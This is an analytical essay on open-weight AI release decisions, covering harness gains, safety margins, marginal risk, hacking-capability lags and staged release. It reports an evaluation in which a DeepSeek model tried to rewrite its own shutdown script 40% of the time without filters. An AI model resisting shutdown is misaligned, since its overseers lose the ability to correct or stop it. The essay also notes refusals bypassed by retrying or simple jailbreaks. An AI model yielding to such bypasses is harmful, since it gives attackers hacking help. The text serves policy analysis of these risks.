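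This works only if checking the results is cheap too. If a person has to spend $50 checking each result, cheaper computation only cuts the cost of a try from $51 to about $50.13. Cheaper computation should therefore raise the risk from automated hacking sooner than the risk from biology, at least while people still have to test biological results by hand.

Repeated attempts can also make a cheap open model a substitute for an expensive closed one. In 2024, Brown and colleagues found that five tries with DeepSeek-Coder-V2 solved 29.6% of a set of software repair problems for $10.80 in total, while one try with GPT-4o solved 24% for $39.

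### Differences from fine-tuning

A shared fine-tuned model is a new file that others can find and test, but a new harness leaves the model unchanged. Anyone searching Hugging Face for dangerous versions of the model would find only the original, and the harness might be an ordinary coding tool that nobody designed for harm.

A harness can also improve many models at once, whereas fine-tuning has to be repeated for each model. DeepSeek-V4-Pro reached 52.8 on ProgramBench with Claude Code, a commercial harness that Anthropic built for its own closed models. A developer who improves a popular harness may raise the abilities of every open-weight model that people connect to it, including models that were tested for release years earlier.

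OpenAI's team tried scaffolding on gpt-oss in 2025 and found little gain in cybersecurity, but those tests could not have included the methods in *SIA* and *Self-Harness*, which appeared the following spring and summer. The LawBench result makes it seem less likely that the small gain in 2025 was due to the weights themselves, though the tasks are too different for it to prove the cybersecurity estimate wrong.

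Fine-tuning and scaffolding also work together. When the *SIA* system could change the weights of gpt-oss-120b as well as its harness, the LawBench score rose from 50% to 70.1%. Testers who try the two methods separately may miss what an attacker could achieve by combining them.

Served models gain from all these methods too, sometimes on the day a new harness comes out, but their developers can respond by retesting the model, limiting how many tokens a customer uses, or withdrawing it. A hundred attempts at the same break-in leave a hundred entries in the developer's logs, although a careful attacker might spread them over several accounts. Davidson and colleagues therefore thought that developers who monitor use and respond to it may need a smaller margin before release. Only the person paying for the computer can limit the number of attempts made with a privately held copy.

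### Studies that find little gain

A defender of the single gate could point out that a better harness often makes very little difference to a strong model. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) ran three open-weight models in three harnesses on 642 software repairs. Changing the harness moved GLM-5.3's score by 0.9 points and Kimi K3's by 1.7. Across all runs, the choice of harness explained only 0.3% of the variation in results.

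Both models scored at least 96% in their best harness, which left almost no room to improve, but Inkling, a weaker model, had more. Its score ranged from 84.1% to 91.6% depending on the harness, and it solved 21 of the 51 hardest tasks in one harness and 32 in another. The harness also affected cost. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in one harness and 2.6 million in another, so someone making repeated attempts could make twice as many for the same money with the cheaper harness.

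A near-perfect score doesn't fully explain why a more complex harness helped so little. On an older version of the same test, Hu and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored well below the maximum in both harnesses, with 33.7% in the simple one and 34.3% in a more complex one. They suggest that repairing software follows a fairly fixed routine, which developers may have trained their models on, so the harness adds little. Rebuilding a whole program is less familiar and more open-ended, and the strongest models gained the most on that task.

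Other comparisons show larger differences. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) compares harnesses on a test for general-purpose AI assistants, and *Mingbird* (2026) reports its largest effect on a single model as 28 points. Switching Grok 4 from a public harness to its developer's own added 14 to 16 points on a software test.

Large gains also deserve some suspicion. *Harness-Delta Attribution* (2026) points out that some harnesses are improved on the same tasks used to report their results, so they may simply have adapted to the test. It separates out that effect and the effect of extra computation, and treats the remainder as an upper bound on general improvement. This correction is useful for measuring a model's general capability. It is less reassuring about misuse, because an attacker may need the harness to work on only one narrow task, and could adapt it to that task given a safe way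 to practise.

Small gains on familiar software repairs are therefore weak evidence about attacks on unfamiliar systems. But they do show that a tester should not assume every future harness will add ten or twenty points.

### Whether the weights set a ceiling

Another reply is that scaffolding can only bring out what the weights already contain, so later gains must have a limit, which a thorough enough test could find.

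In principle, there may be no strict limit to what a model can solve with enough tries. Brown and colleagues point out that a model that gives every possible text some chance, however small, would eventually write the correct answer to anything. But the number of tries needed could be impractically large. When they gave the Pythia models, a family of small open-weight models, 10,000 tries at each of a set of competitive programming problems, no model solved any of them. They suspected the models had seen too little code in training.

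In one of *SIA*'s experiments, the weights also set a practical limit on what rewriting the harness could achieve. The task was for gpt-oss-120b to make a piece of software run faster. Rewriting the harness raised its score only from 0.105 to 0.120, but changing the weights as well raised it to 1.475.

So ceilings exist for particular tasks and methods, but a tester may not be able to tell when a model has reached one. With one try per problem, the Pythia model with 160 million weights solved 0.27% of a set of mathematics problems and none of the programming problems, so it appeared unable to do either. With 10,000 tries per problem, it solved 57% of the mathematics problems but still none of the programming problems.

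The ceiling also depends on the system's other components. A model with a calculator is not limited by its own arithmetic, and GPT-5.4-mini got much of its improvement from code that other models had written. When a stronger model writes the code, the danger often comes from that model, which the attacker could have asked directly. But a served model that would refuse to help with an attack may still write a general-purpose harness, which the attacker can then use with an open-weight model that no longer refuses.

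Davidson and colleagues left open in 2023 whether there is a limit to how much all these methods together can improve a model. Later experiments have found where some of the methods stop helping on some tests. These results are useful, but a developer cannot use them to determine how capable a released model could become over the lifetime of its weights.

### Adding a safety margin

If testers cannot determine a model's maximum ability, they can leave a safety margin. Davidson and colleagues recommend treating every measured ability as a minimum and applying protective measures below the level that would be dangerous. They cite an early Anthropic policy under which a task counted as passed if the model succeeded in 10% of its tries, and a threshold counted as reached once the model had passed half the tasks.

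The 10% rule makes sense because a model with that success rate has a 90% chance of succeeding within 22 tries. But a model that succeeds at a task 2% of the time would count as failing it, even though 100 tries would probably be enough. The developer might notice those 100 tries on a served model but not on an open-weight one, so the required success rate should be much lower for open-weight models.

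Proving that a success rate is low enough by counting failures is hard. If a developer wants no more than a 10% chance that any of 10,000 attack attempts will succeed, the success rate per attempt must be below about 1 in 95,000. To show this with 95% confidence, testers would need about 284,000 failures in a row, which is 28 times the number of attempts the attackers would make. Nobody could run that many trials of a long, expensive task, so testers would have to extrapolate from easier ones.

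A margin in test points has a different weakness, which is that a margin that looks ample on one test can be too small on another. If LawBench measured a dangerous skill and the limit were 45%, a developer who left a 30-point margin would release only models that scored below 15%. In its first harness, gpt-oss-120b scored 13.5% and would have passed, but the rewritten harness would have taken it over the limit. A good tester would not have relied on that first harness, and Davidson and colleagues do say that tests should use the best methods available as well as a margin. Even so, 30 points would have seemed excessive to anyone who had looked only at the software-repair results.

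A better approach is to run the test at several inference budgets and see how the score changes. If the score is still rising at the largest budget, it is clearly a minimum estimate of the model's capability, and the developer has a reason to wait or test further. If it has stayed flat while the budget grew a hundredfold, a moderate margin is easier to defend. However, that result applies only to the harness the testers used, and the score might rise with a different one.

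### How well evaluators have predicted later gains

Setting the size of a margin requires a forecast, and there is very little evidence on how accurate such forecasts are. Most published forecasts concern new models. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025), for example, extrapolates from models' release dates and checks the method against past results. A developer can use this method to estimate what next year's models might do, but not what an already released model might do with a newer harness.

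AISI fitted a trend to the length of cyber tasks that models could complete, and later reported that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had significantly outperformed it. For models released over the past year, the trend was also about 60% steeper when testers allowed 50 million tokens per task instead of 2.5 million. AISI is working on ways to predict the results of runs with large token budgets from runs with small ones, but still describes this as an open question.

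Evaluators have often used too few tokens or too little elicitation to measure what a model can do. The common token budget for FrontierMath rose from 100,000 to 1 million, and McFadyen and colleagues still found gains beyond that. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33% on one software test with light elicitation and 62.2% with stronger elicitation. A developer that had tested only with light elicitation would have needed a margin of nearly 30 points to cover what other people could already do with the model.

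Davidson and colleagues made a broad prediction in 2023 that proved more accurate. They guessed that simple ways of choosing among many answers, such as taking the most common one, might be one-time gains, and that tools and agent harnesses could improve much more. Brown and colleagues soon found that taking the most common answer stopped helping after about 100 tries, while harnesses kept getting better.

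Even that improvement may be slowing for software tasks. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best outside harnesses had their largest advantage over a minimal one in late 2024, when they raised the average success rate by almost 40%, and the gap has since narrowed. AISI could not tell whether harnesses had become less important or the test had become too easy. A developer choosing a margin for an open-weight model would need to know which explanation is correct.

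## How a released model's risk depends on rival models and defences

A released model can become more or less dangerous even if nobody changes its weights or the software around it. A criminal who could find only one capable open-weight model in January may have five to choose from in July. By then, the hospital they wanted to attack may also have patched its network. Tse and colleagues therefore consider society's ability to withstand harm when they set a release threshold. In their scheme, a model with a given ability could be too dangerous to publish this year and acceptable later, or the reverse.

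### Marginal risk at a given time

The usual way to allow for rivals and defences is to estimate marginal risk. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, divide the estimate for deliberate misuse of open models into six steps:

1. Identify the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have.
2. Estimate the risk that already exists without open models.
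3. Describe the defences that already exist.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk, given those defences.
5. Ask how easily defenders could deal with the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

The answers to steps 2 to 5 can all change in a year. Kapoor and colleagues applied the method to two threats in February 2024. They judged that open models added little to the danger from automated searches for software flaws, because attackers already had tools for this and defenders could use the same models. They judged the added risk considerable for sexual images of real people made without their consent. Fine-tuned open models let non-experts make images of specific people, often on an ordinary laptop or phone, and there was no good defence.

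The judgement about software flaws depended on defenders keeping better access to the best tools, and on the balance between attack and defence not shifting dramatically as models improved. A developer that relied on the 2024 judgement in 2026 would have to check whether both conditions still held.

For a single threat, the marginal risk of a published model at time *t* is

*M*(*t*) = *R*₁(*t*) − *R*₀(*t*),

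where *R*₁ is the expected harm with the model public and *R*₀ is the expected harm if the developer had never published it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that criminals attempt 1,000 break-ins a year on a certain kind of network. Each row after the first changes one thing about the situation on release day.

| Situation | Successful break-ins without the model | Successful break-ins with it | Marginal risk |
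|---|---|---|---|
| Release day | 20 | 60 | 40 |
| A rival publishes a stronger model | 80 | 80 | 0 |
| Defenders patch most of the networks | 5 | 15 | 10 |
| A free hacking tool spreads that works well with the model | 30 | 150 | 120 |

A released model's marginal risk falls when a stronger rival appears or when defenders patch their networks, but only patching makes anyone safer. When the rival appears, successful break-ins rise from 60 to 80 a year, while the released model's marginal risk drops to zero. A developer that reported only marginal risk would make the change look like an improvement.

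A test on release day is most likely to miss the case in the last row. A model may be good at moving through a network but bad at getting into one, and a new tool for getting in would then make it far more useful to an attacker. A published account of a successful attack could do the same by supplying a step the model gets wrong. Even a rival model can raise the marginal risk instead of lowering it. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) point out in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* that two models with different strengths may do more harm together than either could alone.

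### How far open models trail closed ones at hacking

The marginal risk of an open-weight model depends heavily on how long attackers would otherwise have to wait for an equally capable one. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, measured this wait for hacking. It tested two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and looked for the closed models that had performed about equally well.

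One part of the study used 70 short tasks, ranging from those suited to a technically minded beginner to those for an expert with more than ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. The other part used simulated networks. In the main one, The Last Ones, a model starts with access to one part of a company's network and must complete a chain of 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens.

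| Open-weight model | Test | Closest closed model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Short tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 | The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | The Last Ones | Worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |

AISI puts the lag at four to seven months, based on its results for GLM-5.2. Its internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025 had found a lag of six to ten months.

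The open models were also much cheaper to run. A full run on the simulated network cost about $85 with either version of Opus, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. On short tasks that both models solved every time, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost 28 cents. These figures use advertised prices, so an attacker's costs could differ. An open model that only matches an older closed one can add risk by making the same attack about 45 times cheaper. Refusals were no real obstacle, since DeepSeek V4-Pro refused only occasionally and complied when the testers tried again.

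AISI did no special elicitation on the open models, so it thinks its results slightly underestimate them. The true lag may therefore be shorter, especially for an attacker willing to fine-tune. The evidence from simulated networks is weaker than that from short tasks because AISI used only a few networks, none with active defenders. The study covers only hacking, and it cannot predict whether open models will keep pace with the unusually large jumps that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026.

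The comparison began to go out of date within weeks. AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested Kimi K3 shortly before Moonshot published its weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. In one run out of ten it completed the whole attack, which only four publicly released closed models had done before. It scored 32% on ExploitBench, above GLM-5.2 but well below GLM-5.3, which was released in August.

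The best closed models were still clearly more reliable than Kimi K3. They gained full control of the target in an average of 20 of ExploitBench's 41 tasks, while Kimi K3 did so in none. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes a similar pattern on another set of long attacks. Every publicly evaluated model had scored zero on that set at the end of 2025. Closed models began to solve parts of it in early 2026, and Kimi K3 followed a few months later but was worse than the closed models at sustaining an attack after a setback.

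### What one refusal buys

If Z.AI had refused to publish GLM-5.2 in June 2026, attackers could still have downloaded Kimi K3, which was better at hacking, about six weeks later.

In AISI's study, the first open-weight model to match an ability appeared four to seven months after a closed laboratory first released it. This lag exists because every leading closed laboratory keeps its best weights private, and any one of them could end most of it by publishing its best model. An open-weight developer with several close rivals controls only the time until the next of them publishes, which is why the full lag should not be credited to that refusal.

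This is the basis of a common argument against refusing to release a model, that the company puts itself at a disadvantage while the public faces the danger anyway. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks in October 2025 took rivals' models into account in some way. OpenAI's framework, for example, lets the company relax its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm this rigorously and judge that relaxing them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It also promises to announce the change and to stay more protective than the rival. The same reasoning matters even more when a company publishes a model's weights, because doing so gives up most of the model's safeguards at once.

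Williams and colleagues list conditions that must hold for a company to claim that its own model adds no risk of misuse. Attackers must know about a rival's model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both. Each condition can fail with open weights. If the stronger rival needs a rack of specialised chips, a weaker model that runs on a laptop can still add risk. Harm from ordinary use, such as bad medical advice, grows with the number of users, however many similar models there are. A company can also overestimate its rival's model, and it cannot take back its own weights when it discovers the mistake.

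The argument is also weaker when several companies use it at once. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) warns that if companies count the risk they expect from competitors, each may act recklessly because it assumes the others will. A reader's reply to *marginal risk is bs*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, gives a hypothetical example. Three developers each have an 80% chance of building an AI system powerful enough to kill everyone, and the first such system has a 90% chance of doing so. The chance of disaster is (1 − 0.2³) × 0.9, or about 89%. If one developer drops out, it is still (1 − 0.2²) × 0.9, or about 86%. Each developer could truthfully say that dropping out would lower the risk by less than three percentage points, even though the risk would be eliminated if all three dropped out.

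A delay of a few months can also be useful. AISI describes the lag as preparation time, in which defenders with access to the best closed models can find and fix weaknesses before attackers get similar models without safeguards. Suppose 10,000 systems have flaws that a new model could exploit, and defenders fix a fifth of the remaining ones each month. About 7,200 would still be exposed after six weeks, and about 3,300 after five months. A five-month delay would therefore let defenders fix about two thirds of the systems before the model's release.

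The benefit of a delay depends on defenders using the time. If nobody patches anything, all 10,000 systems will still be exposed when the model arrives, however long the delay. Some defenders also need the open model itself. GLM-5.2, for example, helped to contain the Hugging Face break-in. A delay of months is probably less useful in biology, where a new vaccine can take years. It would help mainly if someone used it for a quicker measure, such as tighter checks on orders for synthetic DNA.

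Refusing to release a model usually keeps its danger from the public only until another developer openly releases a comparable one. That delay may be six weeks for one model and most of a year for another.

### The decision to release Inkling

In July 2026 the American company Thinking Machines Lab published the weights of Inkling. Its *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) explains that because Inkling and the smaller Inkling-Small were not at the frontier, the company mainly assessed their marginal risk, meaning whether they would add materially to the risk from existing open-weight models.

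Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling Model Card* (2026) concludes that Inkling carried no risk of material uplift beyond what was already available in open-weight models. The company tested whether the Inkling models had dangerous knowledge of weapons and hacking and could put it to practical use. It also tested their responses to harmful requests in 17 languages, through text, images and sound, and fine-tuned them to find out how dangerous others could make them. Four outside organisations examined Inkling before release, including FAR.AI, which covered weapons and hacking, and Apollo Research, which covered deception and sabotage.

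This was a fairly thorough assessment by the standards of open-weight releases. Thinking Machines also wrote that not advancing the most dangerous abilities was "important but not sufficient", so it considered whether Inkling's handling of images and sound, or the ease of customising and running it, might make an existing harmful ability easier to use. This partly answers the objection about switching between models.

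Inkling's general scores fit the conclusion. It solved 54.3% of the problems on SWE-Bench Pro, a software test, against 62.1% for GLM-5.2, and trailed GLM-5.2 by almost 19 points on a test of computer tasks. The safety scores in the card's comparison table are less useful because they measure how well models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. Inkling did better than DeepSeek V4-Pro on one set of adversarial requests, 78% to 36%, but anyone who downloads Inkling can train its refusals away. Scores for hacking and weapons skills with the refusals removed would have been better evidence for this decision.

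The choice of baseline is a bigger problem. A test of marginal risk would pass a model as dangerous as GLM-5.2 even if publishing GLM-5.2 was a mistake. Most of the recent open-weight families that Paskov and colleagues reviewed met none of their evaluation standards, so existing models are a doubtful guide to what is acceptable.

OpenAI's release of gpt-oss in 2025 raised the same difficulty. According to AI Frontiers, OpenAI approved it partly because it was weaker than the best closed models, including the company's own GPT-5, which came out two days later. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* objects that the baseline for this kind of test keeps changing and that the test has no outside oversight. Within weeks of the release, DeepSeek and Alibaba published open-weight models of similar ability without presenting comparable evaluations. And if a company may count its own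 closed models in the baseline, it can justify a riskier open release by launching a stronger closed model first. That launch may not improve an attacker's real alternatives, because a closed model with working filters is a poor substitute for downloadable weights.

Thinking Machines adds that a model held back today can become less risky as circumstances change, which is one reason the company favours staged release. Better defences would be a good reason to publish such a model later. Equally dangerous rival models would also lower its marginal risk, but they would be a much less comfortable reason to publish it.

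### Ten small steps

Small increases can add up across companies as well as across one developer's releases. Suppose every developer may publish a model that scores up to five points above the strongest existing open-weight model on a test of dangerous skills. If ten companies in turn each publish a model that scores four points above the strongest so far, every model passes, but the top open-weight score rises by forty points.

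Individual steps can be too small to measure. ExploitBench has 41 tasks, so a four-point difference is less than two tasks, and a careful tester might report no significant difference between a new model and the baseline ten times in a row.

Equal gains in a test score can also produce very unequal increases in risk. If an attack has ten stages that must all work, and a model completes each stage with probability *p*, the whole attack succeeds with probability *p*¹⁰. As *p* rises from 50% to 90% in ten steps of four percentage points, the attack's chance of success rises from 0.1% to 35%. The first step, from 50% to 54%, adds about a tenth of a percentage point, while the last, from 86% to 90%, adds nearly 13. A developer that saw no harm from the early steps would have little warning of the harm from later ones.

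A five-point rule would have blocked Kimi K3, which scored about eight points above GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench, and GLM-5.3, which scored about 22 points above Kimi K3. But a rule of this kind doesn't limit how quickly releases follow one another, so a company could cover a 22-point gap with five intermediate versions published a week apart. *marginal risk is bs* makes this objection and adds that the number of developers also matters, since ten companies that each raise the risk by 1% a month raise it by 10% together.

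Open weights make the problem worse because the baseline risk can never fall. A developer can withdraw a served model that proves too dangerous, and later models are then compared with a less dangerous baseline. A published model stays available to attackers permanently, so under a purely relative rule, developers can keep citing it to justify releasing models that are just as dangerous. For this reason, *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls it "a slippery slope" to judge open-weight releases only against earlier ones.

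Comparison with rivals is nevertheless becoming formal policy. DeepSeek now sorts its models into risk tiers by comparing them with the strongest open-weight and frontier models (Liu, 2026, *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*). Companies choose different baselines, and some use human performance. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns that when baselines are inconsistent and shifting, total risk can rise undetected.

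### Fixed limits and reviews of the total

The simplest remedy is a fixed baseline. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* contrasts a "post-AI" baseline, which includes the most dangerous models already available, with a "pre-AI" baseline, such as the technology of 2023. Measured against a fixed baseline, the ten releases score 4, 8, 12 and so on up to 40. If the limit is 30, the first seven models pass and the eighth fails at 32, although it is only four points stronger than the seventh.

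A fixed limit should also refer to an absolute amount of harm, because percentage increases can mislead. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* compares heart attacks with shark attacks. If each killed 5% more people, heart attacks would account for nearly all the extra deaths.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says that with fixed limits, a company that keeps to an old standard may fall behind others that proceed with weaker safeguards. In the example, the eighth model's developer stops. If a rival then publishes an equally strong model, the public has gained only the time in between. A limit that binds every developer avoids this problem, but one company cannot create it alone.

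The *International AI Safety Report* proposes first setting a stable level of tolerable risk, then comparing marginal risk with it. A model could have to pass both a marginal-risk test and a fixed limit on risk. The marginal test would stop a single large increase in risk, and the fixed limit would stop a long series of small ones. A developer could still point to rival models to avoid pointless restrictions on a weak model, but not to justify exceeding the fixed limit.

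Another remedy is to review the total from time to time, as Tse and colleagues recommend. A developer can do this for its own models, but the ten releases in the example came from ten companies, so each company would see only four of the forty points. An institute such as AISI is better placed to see the total because it runs the same tasks on many companies' models.

If the ten releases all come within a year, an annual review would reveal all forty points at once. It would be safer to hold a review whenever the strongest open-weight model has gained, say, ten points since the last one. Released weights can't be recalled, so reviews have to lead to action before the total becomes intolerable. Suppose the total becomes intolerable at 40 points, open models gain 40 points a year, and new defences take six months to build. Work on the defences then has to begin when the total reaches 20, even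 though every recent release will still look harmless.

The cumulative argument holds only if defences improve more slowly than models. If society's protection grew by the equivalent of four points with every release, forty points of extra ability would add no risk. The *International AI Safety Report* accepts that stronger defences could keep marginal risk low as models improve. AI Frontiers bases much of its case for openness on such defences, including banks that block suspicious payments, security companies that fix flaws, and suppliers that control the ingredients of weapons. In August 2025 it argued that even the best models gave bad actors only negligible advantages.

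That claim became harder to defend for hacking in 2026, when an open-weight model completed an attack on a simulated company network by itself. But the network had no active defenders, so the result is poor evidence about whether real defences are keeping up. A useful review would have to measure defences as well as models, for example by recording how long hospitals and small firms take to install security updates.

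## Staged access before release and the controls that remain after it

A developer can widen access to a model in steps and publish the weights only at the end. After publication, websites, courts and regulators still have some power over people who use copies of the model. If staged access and these later controls work well enough, the decision to publish the weights matters less than the single-gate model implies.

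### DeepSeek's separate test for weights

On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of how it manages the most serious risks from its models. The summary covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, large-scale manipulation, and loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably steer a model or shut it down. DeepSeek offers its models both online and as downloadable weights, and it assesses the two separately. According to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), each also needs its own approval, so DeepSeek may allow a model on its website but not approve it for download.

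For the weights, DeepSeek puts each new model into one of three tiers.

| Tier | Ability in a risk area | What DeepSeek requires before publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The ordinary safety assessment |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading served models | A red-line analysis, strict safeguards, consideration of a staged release, and approval by an ethics committee |
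| L3 | At least equal to the leading served models | A red-line analysis that finds a documented safety margin, and approval by the committee |

A red line is an outcome that DeepSeek treats as unacceptable, and the analysis estimates how close the model's remaining risk comes to it. If the risk is too high, DeepSeek can pause the release, switch to another version of the model or remove the dangerous ability. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) reports that the company assigns a separate tier for each risk area, so a model with unremarkable general scores can still be L3 for hacking.

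For every model it might publish, DeepSeek also runs tests without the filters used on its own servers. *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026) reports that the company had recently commissioned an outside evaluation from Concordia AI. In that evaluation, according to ChinaTechNews, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40% of the time without the filters and 12% of the time with them. Anyone deciding whether to publish the weights needs the 40% figure, because the filters on DeepSeek's servers do not come with the weights.

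A worst-case test requires both removing the filters and harmful fine-tuning of the kind OpenAI tried on gpt-oss. For L2 models, DeepSeek's policy prioritizes safeguards that keep working after release.

Much of the decision depends on the company's judgement. ChinaTechNews points out that DeepSeek relies on experts instead of fixed numerical limits, and that it has not promised to publish its full analysis of the safety margin for top-tier models. With each model, DeepSeek will publish a statement naming the risks it evaluated and its reasons for release. But outsiders may never learn how large the margin was, or how large DeepSeek thought it should be.

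The ethics committee has at least seven members from teams including management, security, law and product, and can invite outside experts, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy*. DeepSeek also separates the people who evaluate a model from those who manage its release, which should make it harder for a product team to approve its own model. The committee still works for the company, though, and Liu doubts whether AI companies will keep promises to themselves when safety conflicts with profit.

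A model's tier can also change overnight because another developer releases a stronger model. Suppose the policy had applied in August 2026, DeepSeek had judged hacking ability by ExploitBench alone, and Kimi K3, with 32%, had been the strongest open-weight model. A new DeepSeek model that scored 40% would have been L2 on 27 August. On 28 August Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, which had scored 54.4%, so DeepSeek's model would have dropped to L1 and no longer needed the committee's approval. DeepSeek records each model's contribution to cumulative risk, as 程 reports, which could help it notice when the whole field has become more dangerous. But it has not set a total at which it would stop.

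### Two weeks with GLM-5.3

Z.ai had already tried a staged release that summer, when it held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks of further safety work. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* quotes a Concordia AI researcher as saying that, to his knowledge, no Chinese laboratory had publicly delayed an open release for safety reasons before.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
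|---|---|
| 14 August | Z.ai announces GLM-5.3 and gives security partners access |
| 28 August | Z.ai publishes the weights, and other people start posting compressed copies |
| 17 September | CAISI, the US government's testing centre, publishes its assessment of the model's hacking ability |
| 29 September | Anthropic publishes its own assessment |

Both outside assessments appeared after the weights did, too late to affect the release. Testing before release was possible, since CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute had tested Kimi K3 before Moonshot published its weights a month earlier.

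The delay could have helped by giving defenders a head start. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) describes Z.ai's report that its GLM models had found more than 2,400 flaws in open-source software. But Z.ai published that total on the day it announced GLM-5.3, so those discoveries didn't result from the delay. Defenders also have to fix the flaws after they are found. If they fix a fifth of the remaining weaknesses each month, as in the earlier example, they would fix only about a tenth in two weeks.

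Anthropic gave defenders more time with Claude Mythos Preview, which it made available only to trusted partners. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that these partners used it to find more than 10,000 flaws in critical software. The report appeared about five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and it describes GLM-5.3 as putting similar abilities in public hands.

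Z.ai could also have used the two weeks to strengthen the model's refusals. If so, its safeguards were still easy to bypass. Fasano and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time with simple techniques, and the same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, and the comparison strongly favors a served model with several layers of protection. KIberblick, a German site for IT professionals, concludes in *GLM-5.3* that outsiders cannot judge what the delay achieved.

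Z.ai also restricted the model's most sensitive hacking features to vetted partners. According to Axios, Z.ai acknowledged on the day of the announcement that it could not control how people used the model once the weights were public. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts Z.ai's temporary restrictions with those of OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using the models best at exploiting flaws.

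Z.ai had an even earlier chance to act, because it had trained GLM-5.3 to find software flaws. When the model's skill at exploiting them began to grow faster than expected, Z.ai could have paused to reconsider whether to create the ability at all. Tse and colleagues, whose framework Z.ai co-wrote three months later, want developers to estimate before training how much more dangerous the finished model would be without its safeguards, and to take this into account when choosing the model's size.

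### What earlier stages can find out

Thinking Machines Lab has proposed a more general form of staged release. At each step, the developer chooses "the most open option the evidence supports" and uses what it learns to decide on the next step. The steps could include access for vetted defenders, a monitored API, and hosted fine-tuning, in which customers retrain the model on the developer's servers.

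The company bases each step on how dangerous the model is and how well society could cope with it. It admits that the two are in tension, because defenders need access to a capable model to prepare for it, but extending access also lets in more people who might misuse it. The developer also cannot wait indefinitely at each step, since what defenders learn about one model soon goes out of date.

Hosted fine-tuning is probably the most informative of these steps for a developer considering an open-weight release, because it shows what people can turn the model into. The developer can inspect the training data, test the resulting models and close the account of anyone who is building a hacking tool. But hosted fine-tuning would not show what people could do by combining the weights with methods the service does not offer.

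Several stages are more likely to reveal a problem than one. If each of three stages has an independent 40% chance of exposing a hidden danger in a model, all three will miss it about 22% of the time (0.6³), compared with 60% for a single stage. But if the danger appears only after someone removes the model's refusals, and the developer keeps the refusals on throughout, all three stages will miss it for the same reason.

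Attackers may also wait for the release. Someone who knows that the weights will be public in two weeks has little reason to attempt misuse on a monitored server before then. A trial that turns up little misuse is therefore better evidence about ordinary customers than about attackers.

Tse and colleagues recommend staged access for models in their yellow zone. They would also base the amount of testing on how a model compares with the best closed models. A model ahead of the best closed models would get the most intensive evaluation and an outside audit, while one well behind could get a simpler check.

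They also want developers to retest a model after a material change, and they count a change in the release method as one. Approval for API use is therefore not enough for publishing the weights, even if the model has not changed. This is close to DeepSeek's separate assessments. The rule is less useful for changes that other people make, such as a better coding harness, because the developer might not realise it should retest.

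DeepSeek considers loss of control when deciding whether to release weights, while Tse and colleagues leave it out because they see no substantial evidence that publishing the weights makes it worse. Concordia AI's own evaluation of the DeepSeek model is some evidence that publishing them might, since the model interfered with its shutdown more than three times as often without the server's filters. One test on one model isn't conclusive, but it is a reason to include loss of control in tests of open-weight models.

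These schemes also do not specify what evidence is good enough to move to the next stage. Tse and colleagues recommend a "holistic judgment" of the model's ability, who might use it, where they might run it, and society's resilience. Thinking Machines does not say how much evidence its most open option would need. This flexibility is reasonable while the science is immature, but it means two careful companies could test the same model and make opposite decisions.

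Before publishing the weights, a developer can drop a partner, shut the API or turn off fine-tuning. Staged access can improve the evidence for deciding whether to publish, and it may prevent a bad release, but publishing the weights is still the last decision the developer controls.

### Who the remaining controls can reach

Tse and colleagues say that if a developer discovers after publication that a model belongs in the red zone, the response has to come from the wider ecosystem. The table gives a rough judgement of how much each remaining control could do about three kinds of user.

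| Control | A company that serves a copy to customers | A hobbyist who uses a popular download site | A group with a private copy |
|---|---|---|---|
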